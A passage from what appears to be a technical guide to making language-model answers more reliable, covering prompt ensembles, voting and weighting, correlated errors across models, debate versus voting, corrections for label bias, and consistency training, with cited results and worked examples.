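1. Write the variants, or have a model generate them. They can differ in wording, in format (labels, punctuation, line breaks), or in the order of the options or worked examples.
2. Check that every variant still asks the same question.
3. Test each variant on labelled questions and drop any that is clearly worse than the others.
4. Send all the variants to the model, in parallel if you can.
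5. Write equivalent answers the same way, then take a majority vote or average the probabilities.

A person should do step 2, or at least check a sample. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated rewordings of instructions for a simulated robot and kept only those that a second language model judged equivalent and whose embeddings were close to the original's. One team member then read the 240 rewordings used and judged that 78 of them, almost a third, changed the task. That is only one reader's opinion, but it suggests that automatic checks let many bad rewordings through.

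### Voting or averaging

Suppose you ask a yes-or-no question in three wordings, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. "Yes" wins a majority vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.40, so averaging returns "no". Averaging lets one confident answer outweigh two uncertain ones, whereas a vote counts all three equally. Averaging is therefore better if confident answers tend to be right, and worse if some wordings make the model overconfident.

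You face the same choice when you can't see the probabilities. If you draw 100 samples for each of the three wordings, you get about 55, 55 and 10 "yes" votes. Pooling them gives "no" by 180 votes to 120, which matches the average. If you instead take the majority for each wording and then vote across the three results, you usually get "yes". With one sample per wording, "yes" wins about 35% of the time.

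An average can also serve as a confidence score without changing the answer. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, let robot models act on the original instruction but averaged their confidence over several rewordings of it. This consistently brought the models' confidence closer to their success rate.

### Weighting the prompts

A plain vote works badly when some prompts are much better than others, or when several produce the same errors. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) therefore weighted the prompts using *weak supervision*, which estimates without labelled answers how accurate each prompt is and which prompts depend on one another.

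A simplified version with three prompts and two possible answers shows how this can work. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of prompt i, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If the prompts make independent errors, prompts i and j agree with probability (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2. You can observe how often they agree, so you know each product mᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and

a₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, prompts 1 and 3 on 58%, and prompts 2 and 3 on 56%. Then a₁a₂ is 0.48, a₁a₃ is 0.16 and a₂a₃ is 0.12. If all three prompts do better than chance, a₁ is 0.8, so prompt 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for prompt 2 and 60% for prompt 3.

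The best weight for each vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's accuracy. For three prompts with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. Prompt 1 therefore outweighs the other two combined, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a plain vote. The calculation fails if two prompts are nearly identical, because they agree even when they are wrong, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The method therefore also has to estimate which prompts depend on one another.

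Across 20 benchmarks and 14 open models from 2022 or earlier, *Ask Me Anything* raised accuracy by an average of 10.2 points over a single prompt with three worked examples. The method weights votes from different prompts, but it also rewrites each task as an open-ended question, so the weighting accounts for only part of that gain.

### Accuracy and spread

A prompt ensemble can raise accuracy, reduce how much it varies between wordings, or do both. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had models answer questions under three interpretations and then took a vote. The table shows accuracy in per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

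| Model | Direct question | Worst to best interpretation | Average interpretation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9 | 60.1 to 75.2 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-3.5-i | 60.6 | 64.5 to 66.8 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 | 80.4 | 69.8 to 79.6 | 73.6 | 77.9 |

The vote beat the average interpretation for all three models but never beat the best one. It's therefore most useful when you have no labelled questions for finding the best wording. With GPT-3.5, voting scored 5.7 points higher on average than picking an interpretation at random, and it avoided the risk of getting only 60.1%. With GPT-4, voting took extra calls and was less accurate than asking the direct question.

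A vote's result can still vary with the prompt wordings used. You can measure this by building several ensembles from separate sets of wordings and comparing their accuracy.

Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, reduced the spread in accuracy across prompt formats without voting, so their method needs only one call per question. The worked examples in a prompt normally all use the same format. Their method, Mixture of Formats, presents each example in a different format and asks the model to rewrite it in another. They tested ten formatting variations of each kind of prompt. The table shows Llama-3-70B's accuracy in per cent on four of their tasks, and the spread in percentage points.

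| Task | One format: worst to best | Spread | Mixed formats: worst to best | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 317 | 13.9 to 22.9 | 9.0 | 71.2 to 79.5 | 8.3 |
| 1347 | 24.8 to 52.4 | 27.6 | 46.4 to 53.5 | 7.1 |
| 1502 | 44.3 to 66.6 | 22.3 | 47.9 to 63.9 | 16.0 |
| 1612 | 62.4 to 83.9 | 21.5 | 78.7 to 85.1 | 6.4 |

On tasks 1347 and 1612, mixing formats reduced the spread because the worst result rose by more than 16 points and the best by only about one. On task 317, accuracy rose by more than 55 points but the spread hardly changed. On task 1502, the spread narrowed partly because the best result got worse. A smaller spread is not always an improvement, so it helps to report the worst and best accuracy too. The method increased the spread on some other tasks, and Ngweta and colleagues don't know why.

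### Several wordings or several samples of one?

If you can afford five calls per question, you can send five wordings once each or one wording five times. Let W be the variance between wordings and S the variance between samples of the same wording. The average score over k calls then varies around the question's overall success rate with variance

If W is the variance between prompt wordings and S is the average variance between samples of the same wording, the mean of k outputs has variance W + S/k for k samples of one randomly chosen wording, or (W + S)/k for one sample from each of k randomly chosen wordings.

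In the example table, W was 0.080 and S was 0.0625. With five calls, the variance is 0.0925 if they all use the same wording and 0.0285, less than a third as much, if each uses a different one. Using several wordings makes the result depend less on which wording you chose. But as with resampling, this helps only on questions where the right answer is the most common one across wordings.

*RE-PRESENT* (2026) tested ensembles of small models on questions with a list of candidate answers and found that changing the presentation improved accuracy more than repeating it. Repeating a call with the same presentation raised accuracy by 0.37 points for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 0.26 points for models with 14 to 32 billion. Combining two changed presentations, one limited to the two leading candidates and one with the order reversed, raised it by 1.14 and 0.76 points for a similar number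 of extra tokens. Random reordering also helped, so the benefit didn't depend on that particular pair of changes.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve different prompts for checking a proof with twelve runs of the best one. Using different prompts produced more accurate verdicts, and the verdicts were more consistent when the whole procedure was repeated. This was true even though the single prompt had the advantage of a voting threshold chosen after the results were known. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked about as well as using the basic prompt. The twelve prompts covered different kinds of mistakes rather than rephrasing the same instructions.

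Using different prompts can give steadier verdicts by reducing the variance in the number of acceptances. If prompt i accepts a proof with probability pᵢ, that variance is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Twelve runs of a prompt that accepts half the time have a variance of 3. If six prompts accept 90% of the time and six accept 10% of the time, the expected count is still six, but the variance is only 1.08, so the count is less likely to cross the threshold from one vote to the next.

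Li, Tan and colleagues found the opposite with OpenVLA, a robot model fine-tuned on only one wording of each instruction. They combined actions by choosing the one closest to all the others.

| Instructions used at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training wording, one greedy action | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase, one greedy action | 47.6% |
| One paraphrase, four samples | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases, one greedy action each | 53.2% |
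| Training wording and three paraphrases | 68.8% |

Using three paraphrases was no better than sampling one paraphrase four times, and both did far worse than the training wording. Adding the paraphrases to the training wording lowered its success rate by nearly 17 points. Li, Tan and colleagues explain this by splitting the error of an average action into noise, which shrinks as you add members, and bias, which is the average of the biases from all the wordings. Different wordings therefore help only if their biases partly cancel or are no larger than the bias you started with. This is an extreme case, because most language models have seen many ways of asking for the same thing. But if tests show that one wording is clearly the best, resampling it is probably better than mixing in others.

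### When different models make the same mistakes

Different models can outvote an error that one model makes under every wording, provided the others don't make it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

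On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression for the Stanford leaderboard, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. The questions may explain part of this agreement, since accurate models mostly miss those with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

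Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Finding out which models differ requires testing them on your own labelled questions to measure both how often they are wrong on the same questions (the error correlation) and how often their wrong answers match.

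Larger groups of models also make matching errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the votes. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

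*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Whether majority voting helps depends on what you compare it with. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it "does not help", but the vote scored almost ten points above the models' average accuracy of 74.6%, which is what you would expect from picking a model at random, and it beat eleven of the fifteen models. If you had no labelled questions and didn't know which model was best, voting would avoid the risk of choosing one that scored only 57.7%. With labelled questions, you would choose Gemini and pay for one call instead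 of fifteen.

Shared errors still made the majority vote less accurate. If the 15 models had been right independently at their average rate, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answers, and a poor guide to how much a better voting rule could recover. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they referred to a document the models didn't have.

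### When a weaker model helps

Suppose your best model is right with probability a. You add two weaker models, each right with probability p, and take a vote. There are two possible answers and the errors are independent. The vote differs from the best model only when both weaker models disagree with it. This corrects a wrong answer with probability (1 − a)p² and spoils a right one with probability a(1 − p)², so the vote is better than the best model alone if

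(p/(1 − p))² > a/(1 − a)

If the best of three models is right 90% of the time and the other two are equally accurate, a majority vote beats the best model only when the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. This assumes the models make errors independently. If the two weaker models tend to be wrong together, they need to be more accurate than that. With real models, you can use labelled questions to count how many of the best model's answers the vote corrects and how many it spoils, instead of relying on this calculation.

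In Colombian law, five of the other 14 models would have met this condition with Gemini if their errors had been independent. The remaining nine were not accurate enough, but they cast most of the votes. A vote among only the strongest models might therefore do better than a vote of all fifteen, though shared errors could cancel the gain.

Researchers have also compared mixed and single-model ensembles in which a model writes the final answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a question and then gave their answers to another model to combine. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The benchmark uses a judge based on GPT-4 to compare answers to everyday requests.

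Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They replaced the six different models with six samples from the strongest one, which they call Self-MoA. In their runs, the mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA scored 65.7%. Individually, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, so the mixture included answers from some much weaker models.

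They then varied the models and temperatures on three tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Results improved with both the average accuracy of the answers and their diversity. On every test, raising average accuracy by one standard deviation had 1.4 to 3.2 times as large an effect as raising diversity by one standard deviation.

A second model can still help if it is about as accurate as the first. Adding the equally accurate Llama-3.1-8B to 30 combined samples from Qwen2-7B raised the MMLU score by around 2%, while adding a coding model that was about 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. But equal accuracy didn't guarantee a gain. In a separate test with six answers, three each from Qwen and Llama scored 70.7%, while six from Llama alone scored 71.3%.

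Mixing models also helped slightly when they had different strengths and the type of question wasn't known in advance. On an even mix of the three tests, the best mixture of models scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated samples from the best all-round model. Sending each question to the specialist model for its subject scored 62.7%, a larger gain than mixing gave. The gains may differ with voting, because a model that writes the final answer can ignore a weak contribution, whereas a vote counts it in full.

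### Does discussion add anything to the vote?

In *multi-agent debate*, several models (or copies of one) answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote over the final answers usually determines the group's answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether the discussion improves on a vote over the first answers. They used five copies of one model on seven tests, with two, three or five rounds of debate.

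| Model | Single answer | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote needed five replies per question, while even a two-round debate needed fifteen, so debate did worse with more computation. But for Qwen, the difference comes entirely from one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. Over the other six tests, the two were almost equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic test.

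Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of debate in which each participant's belief is like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. A participant hears an answer drawn with the same odds and adds a ball of that colour. With probability 0.6, the share of right balls rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The expected share is

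0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

so it doesn't change. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. Individual debates can move towards or away from the right answer, but on average the participants are no more likely to be right than when they started.

This proof uses an urn model in which participants only count answers. It leaves out the possibility that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, which is what people who use debate hope for. In the experiments, which are stronger evidence, the participants' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds. Discussion can also make the final vote worse without changing that average, because participants who copy one another no longer make independent errors.

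Some results favour debate. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, one form of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 56.3% for debate followed by a vote and 53.2% for self-consistency, using small models on four tests. Most of that gain came from competition mathematics, and self-consistency was slightly better on MMLU. The two methods didn't use equal numbers of tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the discussion or the extra computation helped.

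Even after models debate a question, the majority can outvote a model that is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the lone dissenter was right in a quarter of those cases. Having another language model read the debate and pick the winner was less accurate than the vote. A small classifier trained on records of earlier debates did better. When it overruled the majority, about four in five of the changes that affected correctness were improvements, although He and colleagues tuned its threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

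## Correcting a model's label probabilities for prompt bias

If most prompts in an ensemble share a bias towards one label, ensembling can't correct it. But if you can read the probability the model gives to each label, you can estimate the bias and remove it. This takes at most a few dozen extra calls per prompt, and sometimes none, and doesn't change the model's weights.

### Where the lean comes from

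A typical prompt for classifying film reviews shows a few labelled reviews, then the new review followed by "Sentiment:". The software takes the model's probabilities for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word, rescales them to add up to 1, and returns the label with the higher one. These probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so one label can have an advantage that doesn't come from the new review.

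In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three causes of this advantage in GPT-3. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. With one negative and one positive review as the examples, a small version of GPT-3 was right 88.5% of the time when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

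For one prompt, accuracy was highest, at 94%, when the model answered "positive" only above a probability of 68%, instead of the usual 50%. The model's probabilities already separated good reviews from bad ones, but the usual cut-off was too low for that prompt.

Newer models have the same fault. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on film reviews, changing only the words used as labels. With "strong" and "weak", all five models used both labels about equally often. With "kind" and "cruel", four models answered "kind" for at least 99% of the reviews. Half the reviews were positive, so these four scored about 50%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy alone would not reveal the cause, so it helps to count how often a system returns each label.

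### A different problem from confidence

"Calibration" usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, for example, does this by dividing every label's score by the same number, so the top label never changes. A correction for prompt bias, by contrast, is meant to change the top label on some inputs. Zhao and colleagues compare this correction to zeroing a set of scales before use.

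Label bias and overconfidence can occur separately. Suppose a model gives "positive" 99% on half the inputs and "negative" 99% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time. It may not favour either label, but it is badly overconfident. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in computer systems, counts how often models predict "positive" but doesn't treat that count as a measure of whether their probabilities are accurate.

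### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

*Contextual calibration*, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, replaces the real input with something empty, such as "N/A", and reads the label probabilities. Any departure from an even split is taken as the prompt's bias. For a real input x, you then divide:

corrected p(y) = [p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")], rescaled so that the labels add up to 1

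Suppose the model assigns 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "positive" to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review. With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 70%.

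In early tests, correcting for prompt bias raised accuracy substantially when the bias was large. When GPT-3 sorted news articles into four topics with no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with eight examples, accuracy was already 95.6%, and calibration left it almost unchanged at 95.3%.

How much correction improves accuracy depends on which empty input is used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction and ranged from 69.1% to 79.4% with it. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

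Some tasks have no neutral empty input. In the QNLI test, for example, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Replacing both the sentence and the question with "N/A" makes them match, so the model is more likely to say yes. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%.

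### Using random words from the same domain

An empty input also doesn't reveal any bias that comes from the subject matter. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave the open model GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral. The model showed no preference. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the tweets were almost evenly split between the two classes.

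Their method, *domain-context calibration*, mixes up all the words in the unlabelled texts and draws as many as an average text contains. It repeats this M times (they used 20), averages the label probabilities, and divides by the average:

corrected p(y) ∝ p(y | x) / [(1/M) Σⱼ p(y | random textⱼ)]

The table shows the average score on three tests of detecting hate, irony and offensive language in tweets. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, in per cent.

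| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fei and colleagues chose these tests because their subject matter caused a strong bias, which is where the method helps most. Calibrating with random words, like calibrating with "N/A", can fail when the task is to compare two texts. On QNLI, for example, domain-context calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.6%.

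### Using the batch itself

*Batch Calibration*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, needs no artificial input. You run the model on a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs, average the log-probability of each label, and subtract that average:

corrected score(y) = ln p(y | x) − (1/M) Σᵢ ln p(y | xᵢ)

The prediction is the label with the highest corrected score. With two labels, the prediction is "positive" if the input's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are above the batch average.

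Suppose a prompt favours "positive", and a batch contains two good reviews and two bad ones. The model gives "positive" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for the good reviews and 0.70 and 0.60 for the bad ones, so without a correction it labels all four "positive". The log-odds are 2.94, 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, with an average of 1.60. The correction labels a review "positive" only if its log-odds are above this average, which gives all four reviews the right label.

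Now suppose the prompt has no bias, but nine of the ten reviews in the batch are positive. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for six of them, 0.7 for three, and 0.2 for the negative review, so it labels all ten correctly. The average log-odds are 1.43, but the three reviews at 0.7 have log-odds of 0.85, so Batch Calibration changes them to "negative" and accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. The average favours "positive" in both batches, and the probabilities alone don't show whether the prompt or the reviews are responsible.

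Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results, but a batch that small can easily be lopsided by chance. If two labels are equally common overall, at least eight of ten random inputs will share a label about 11% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also describe keeping a running average over successive batches, which reduces this risk. A running average doesn't help if most of the incoming texts really do have the same label, as they might in a spam or fraud filter.

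If you have labelled examples, you can multiply the average by a strength γ before subtracting it, and choose the γ that gives the highest accuracy. A γ of 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. In one comparison on 13 tests, this raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. Tuning γ should help more when one label is much more common than the others, provided the labelled examples have the same mix of labels as the real inputs.

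The next table shows average accuracy on the same 13 tests, with one example per class in the prompt. PaLM 2-L is a larger version of the model.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Although Batch Calibration had the best average score, it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three points on each of two tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

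Guo and Yuan compared the corrections on their newer models. In 45 cases, the model gave nearly the same label whatever the input. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch Calibration rebalanced the labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. It could not restore accuracy in the other nine because the probabilities contained no information about the input after the bias was removed. The test sets had equal numbers of each label, which is the ideal case for Batch Calibration.

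Zhou and colleagues cite a related correction for the order of multiple-choice options. Zheng and colleagues (2023) estimate a model's bias toward each position by permuting the options.

### How the correction compares with other methods

The broadest comparison is by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*. They used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and 52 tasks that involve choosing among options or labels. For each task they wrote the prompt in ten formats, which differed in capitals, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of the options. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples. They compared it with:

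- Batch Calibration;
- template ensembles, which average the label probabilities over five formats;
- sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalises answers whose probabilities change when random tokens replace 15% of the input;
- fine-tuning on labelled examples written in many formats, with or without an extra penalty for answering differently in different formats.

Batch Calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread across formats on six. Template ensembles reduced the spread on four models but were less accurate than the ordinary prompt, because a single bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning raised accuracy the most, as expected of the only method that used labelled data. But it reduced the spread on just one model and increased it on another, and the version with the extra penalty was worse on both accuracy and spread.

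They then removed examples from each task until 90% of the remaining ones had the same label. Accuracy is misleading on such a test, since a system that always gives the common label scores 90%. They instead used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for such a system. The table shows each method's average rank by this measure, where rank 1 is best.

| Method | Original label mix | 90% one label |
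|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on many formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

All the methods scored lower on the unbalanced tasks, but Batch Calibration dropped the most and scored below the ordinary prompt. Before using Batch Calibration, it is therefore worth roughly estimating how common each label is in the real inputs, for example by having a person label a small random sample.

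In the same comparison, just reading the probabilities improved results over the usual alternative, which is to let the model write its answer and check whether the text matches a label. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 55% with written answers and 66% when the software picked the most probable option, and the standard deviation across formats fell from 16 points to about 1.5. Llama 3.1 8B had the same accuracy either way, but its standard deviation fell by almost half. Part of the difference may come from strict matching, which counts a right answer as wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly.

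### When you can't read the label probabilities

Many closed models return only text, which rules out all three corrections. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore tested a majority vote over several formats on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the tasks. Before voting, these larger models had average spreads of 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16 and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, though, the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Voting reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and hardly changed accuracy. It avoided the template ensemble's loss of accuracy, probably because a bad format contributes only one vote.

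Even if label probabilities are available, long reasoning makes them less useful for correcting bias. The chain of thought has usually settled the answer already, so the final label's probability is little evidence of the prompt's bias. You would need the label's probability averaged over all the chains the model might write. You can estimate this by sampling, but measuring a share near 50% to within five points takes about 400 replies. If the model gives the same wrong label every time, the right label's share is zero, and dividing it by any estimate of the bias leaves it at zero.

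Some hosted services now return label probabilities directly. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested models that take a list of options and return a probability for each without writing any text. One of them, Jev, which is available through an API, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so an unlikely option can come back as exactly zero. This happened to the correct option on 0.4% to 7% of questions, depending on the test, and reweighting can't fix those answers.

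They also tested a correction for changes in how common each label is. Let s(y) be the model's average probability for label y on an earlier, unlabelled sample, and let q(y) be an estimate of that label's share in the new batch, starting at s(y). The method alternates between two steps:

1. Multiply each p(y | x) by q(y)/s(y) and rescale so that the labels add up to 1.
2. Set q(y) to the average of these new probabilities over the batch, and repeat until it stops changing.

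Suppose s is 0.5 for both labels and q settles at 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative". A review with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then moves to 0.86 and 0.14, because this method treats the batch's lean toward "positive" as a real change in the inputs. It therefore leaves any prompt bias in the earlier sample uncorrected. Batch Calibration would treat the same lean as an error and lower the review's probability of "positive".

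Under simulated changes in the label mix, the method reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect in the other three tests. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the gap much more.

Some systems pick new worked examples for every question, such as those most similar to it. Each question then has its own prompt and its own bias, so one fixed correction doesn't fit them all, and measuring the bias separately for each question takes a lot of computation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the bias with less computation as the examples change.

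If you can get labelled examples, training a small classifier may make the correction unnecessary. Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa-v3-large, a much older and smaller kind of model, outperformed Jev at classifying hate speech after training on 100 to 250 labelled posts. But it didn't clearly outperform Jev at sorting requests to a digital assistant, even with about 15,000 labelled requests.

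## Training a model to give the same answer to rephrased questions

Consistency training replaces a prompt ensemble's extra calls on every question with one round of fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning on 10,000 questions in five wordings each takes 50,000 training passes. With short answers, a training pass takes about three times as much computation as a call, so the training uses about as much computation as 150,000 calls. A vote over five wordings makes four extra calls per question, so training uses less computation than voting after about 37,500 questions. Consistency training requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and it is only worthwhile if one call to the trained model is as reliable as the vote.

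### From altered images to reworded facts

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. An altered copy of an unlabelled example should get the same label as the original, so training can penalise any difference between the model's two predictions without knowing the correct label.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, paraphrased film reviews by translating them from English into French and back. With only 20 labelled reviews, their method (UDA) misclassified 4.2% of reviews, fewer than the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled ones.

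They explain this as labels spreading along chains of paraphrases. If A paraphrases B and B paraphrases C, a label on A also applies to B and C. Suppose such chains link the reviews into k equally common groups, and you label m reviews at random. The share of new reviews whose group has no label is (1 − 1/k)ᵐ. With ten labels, that share is 78% for 40 groups and 6% for four. More varied paraphrases join groups, so you need fewer labels. But a paraphrase that changes the right answer also joins two groups, and labels then spread to examples with a different right answer.

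*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined consistency training with pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by the model itself. The model first classifies a slightly shifted or flipped image. If it gives one class a probability of at least 95%, the model is trained to assign that class to a heavily distorted copy of the image. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 5%, compared with 50% for pseudo-labels alone and 54% for an older consistency method that used only light alterations.

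*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) tested whether models give the same factual answer when a prompt is rephrased. Its test, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. ParaRel uses only facts with one right answer and restricts models to a list of candidates, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains. RoBERTa and ALBERT were less consistent than the older BERT, although they did better on other tasks. Further pretraining with a consistency loss improved both consistency and factual accuracy.

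Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, then trained for consistency without labelled data. Their method, *swarm distillation*, trains a model's answers to two wordings of the same question to match each other. It raised the accuracy of a prompt ensemble on 9 of 11 data sets for T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The gain was about ten points on RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another.

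### The consistency loss

Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question, and q its probabilities for a rewording of it. Consistency training with labels minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × D(p, q)

The task loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives the right answer, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and λ sets how much consistency counts. A common choice for D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

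KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

This is zero if the distributions are identical. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) states UDA's loss in this form.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the model gives it 0.9 under the original wording and 0.6 under the rewording. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

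The task loss on the original wording is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so with λ = 1 the total is 0.331. Swapping the two wordings changes the divergence to 0.311. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* doesn't depend on the order. It averages the two distributions' divergences from their midpoint (here 0.75 for "yes"), which gives 0.063 for this pair.

### Why consistency alone can fail

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for every question, its divergence is zero on every pair. Training on the consistency term alone can therefore end in *collapse*, where the model's output no longer depends on the question.

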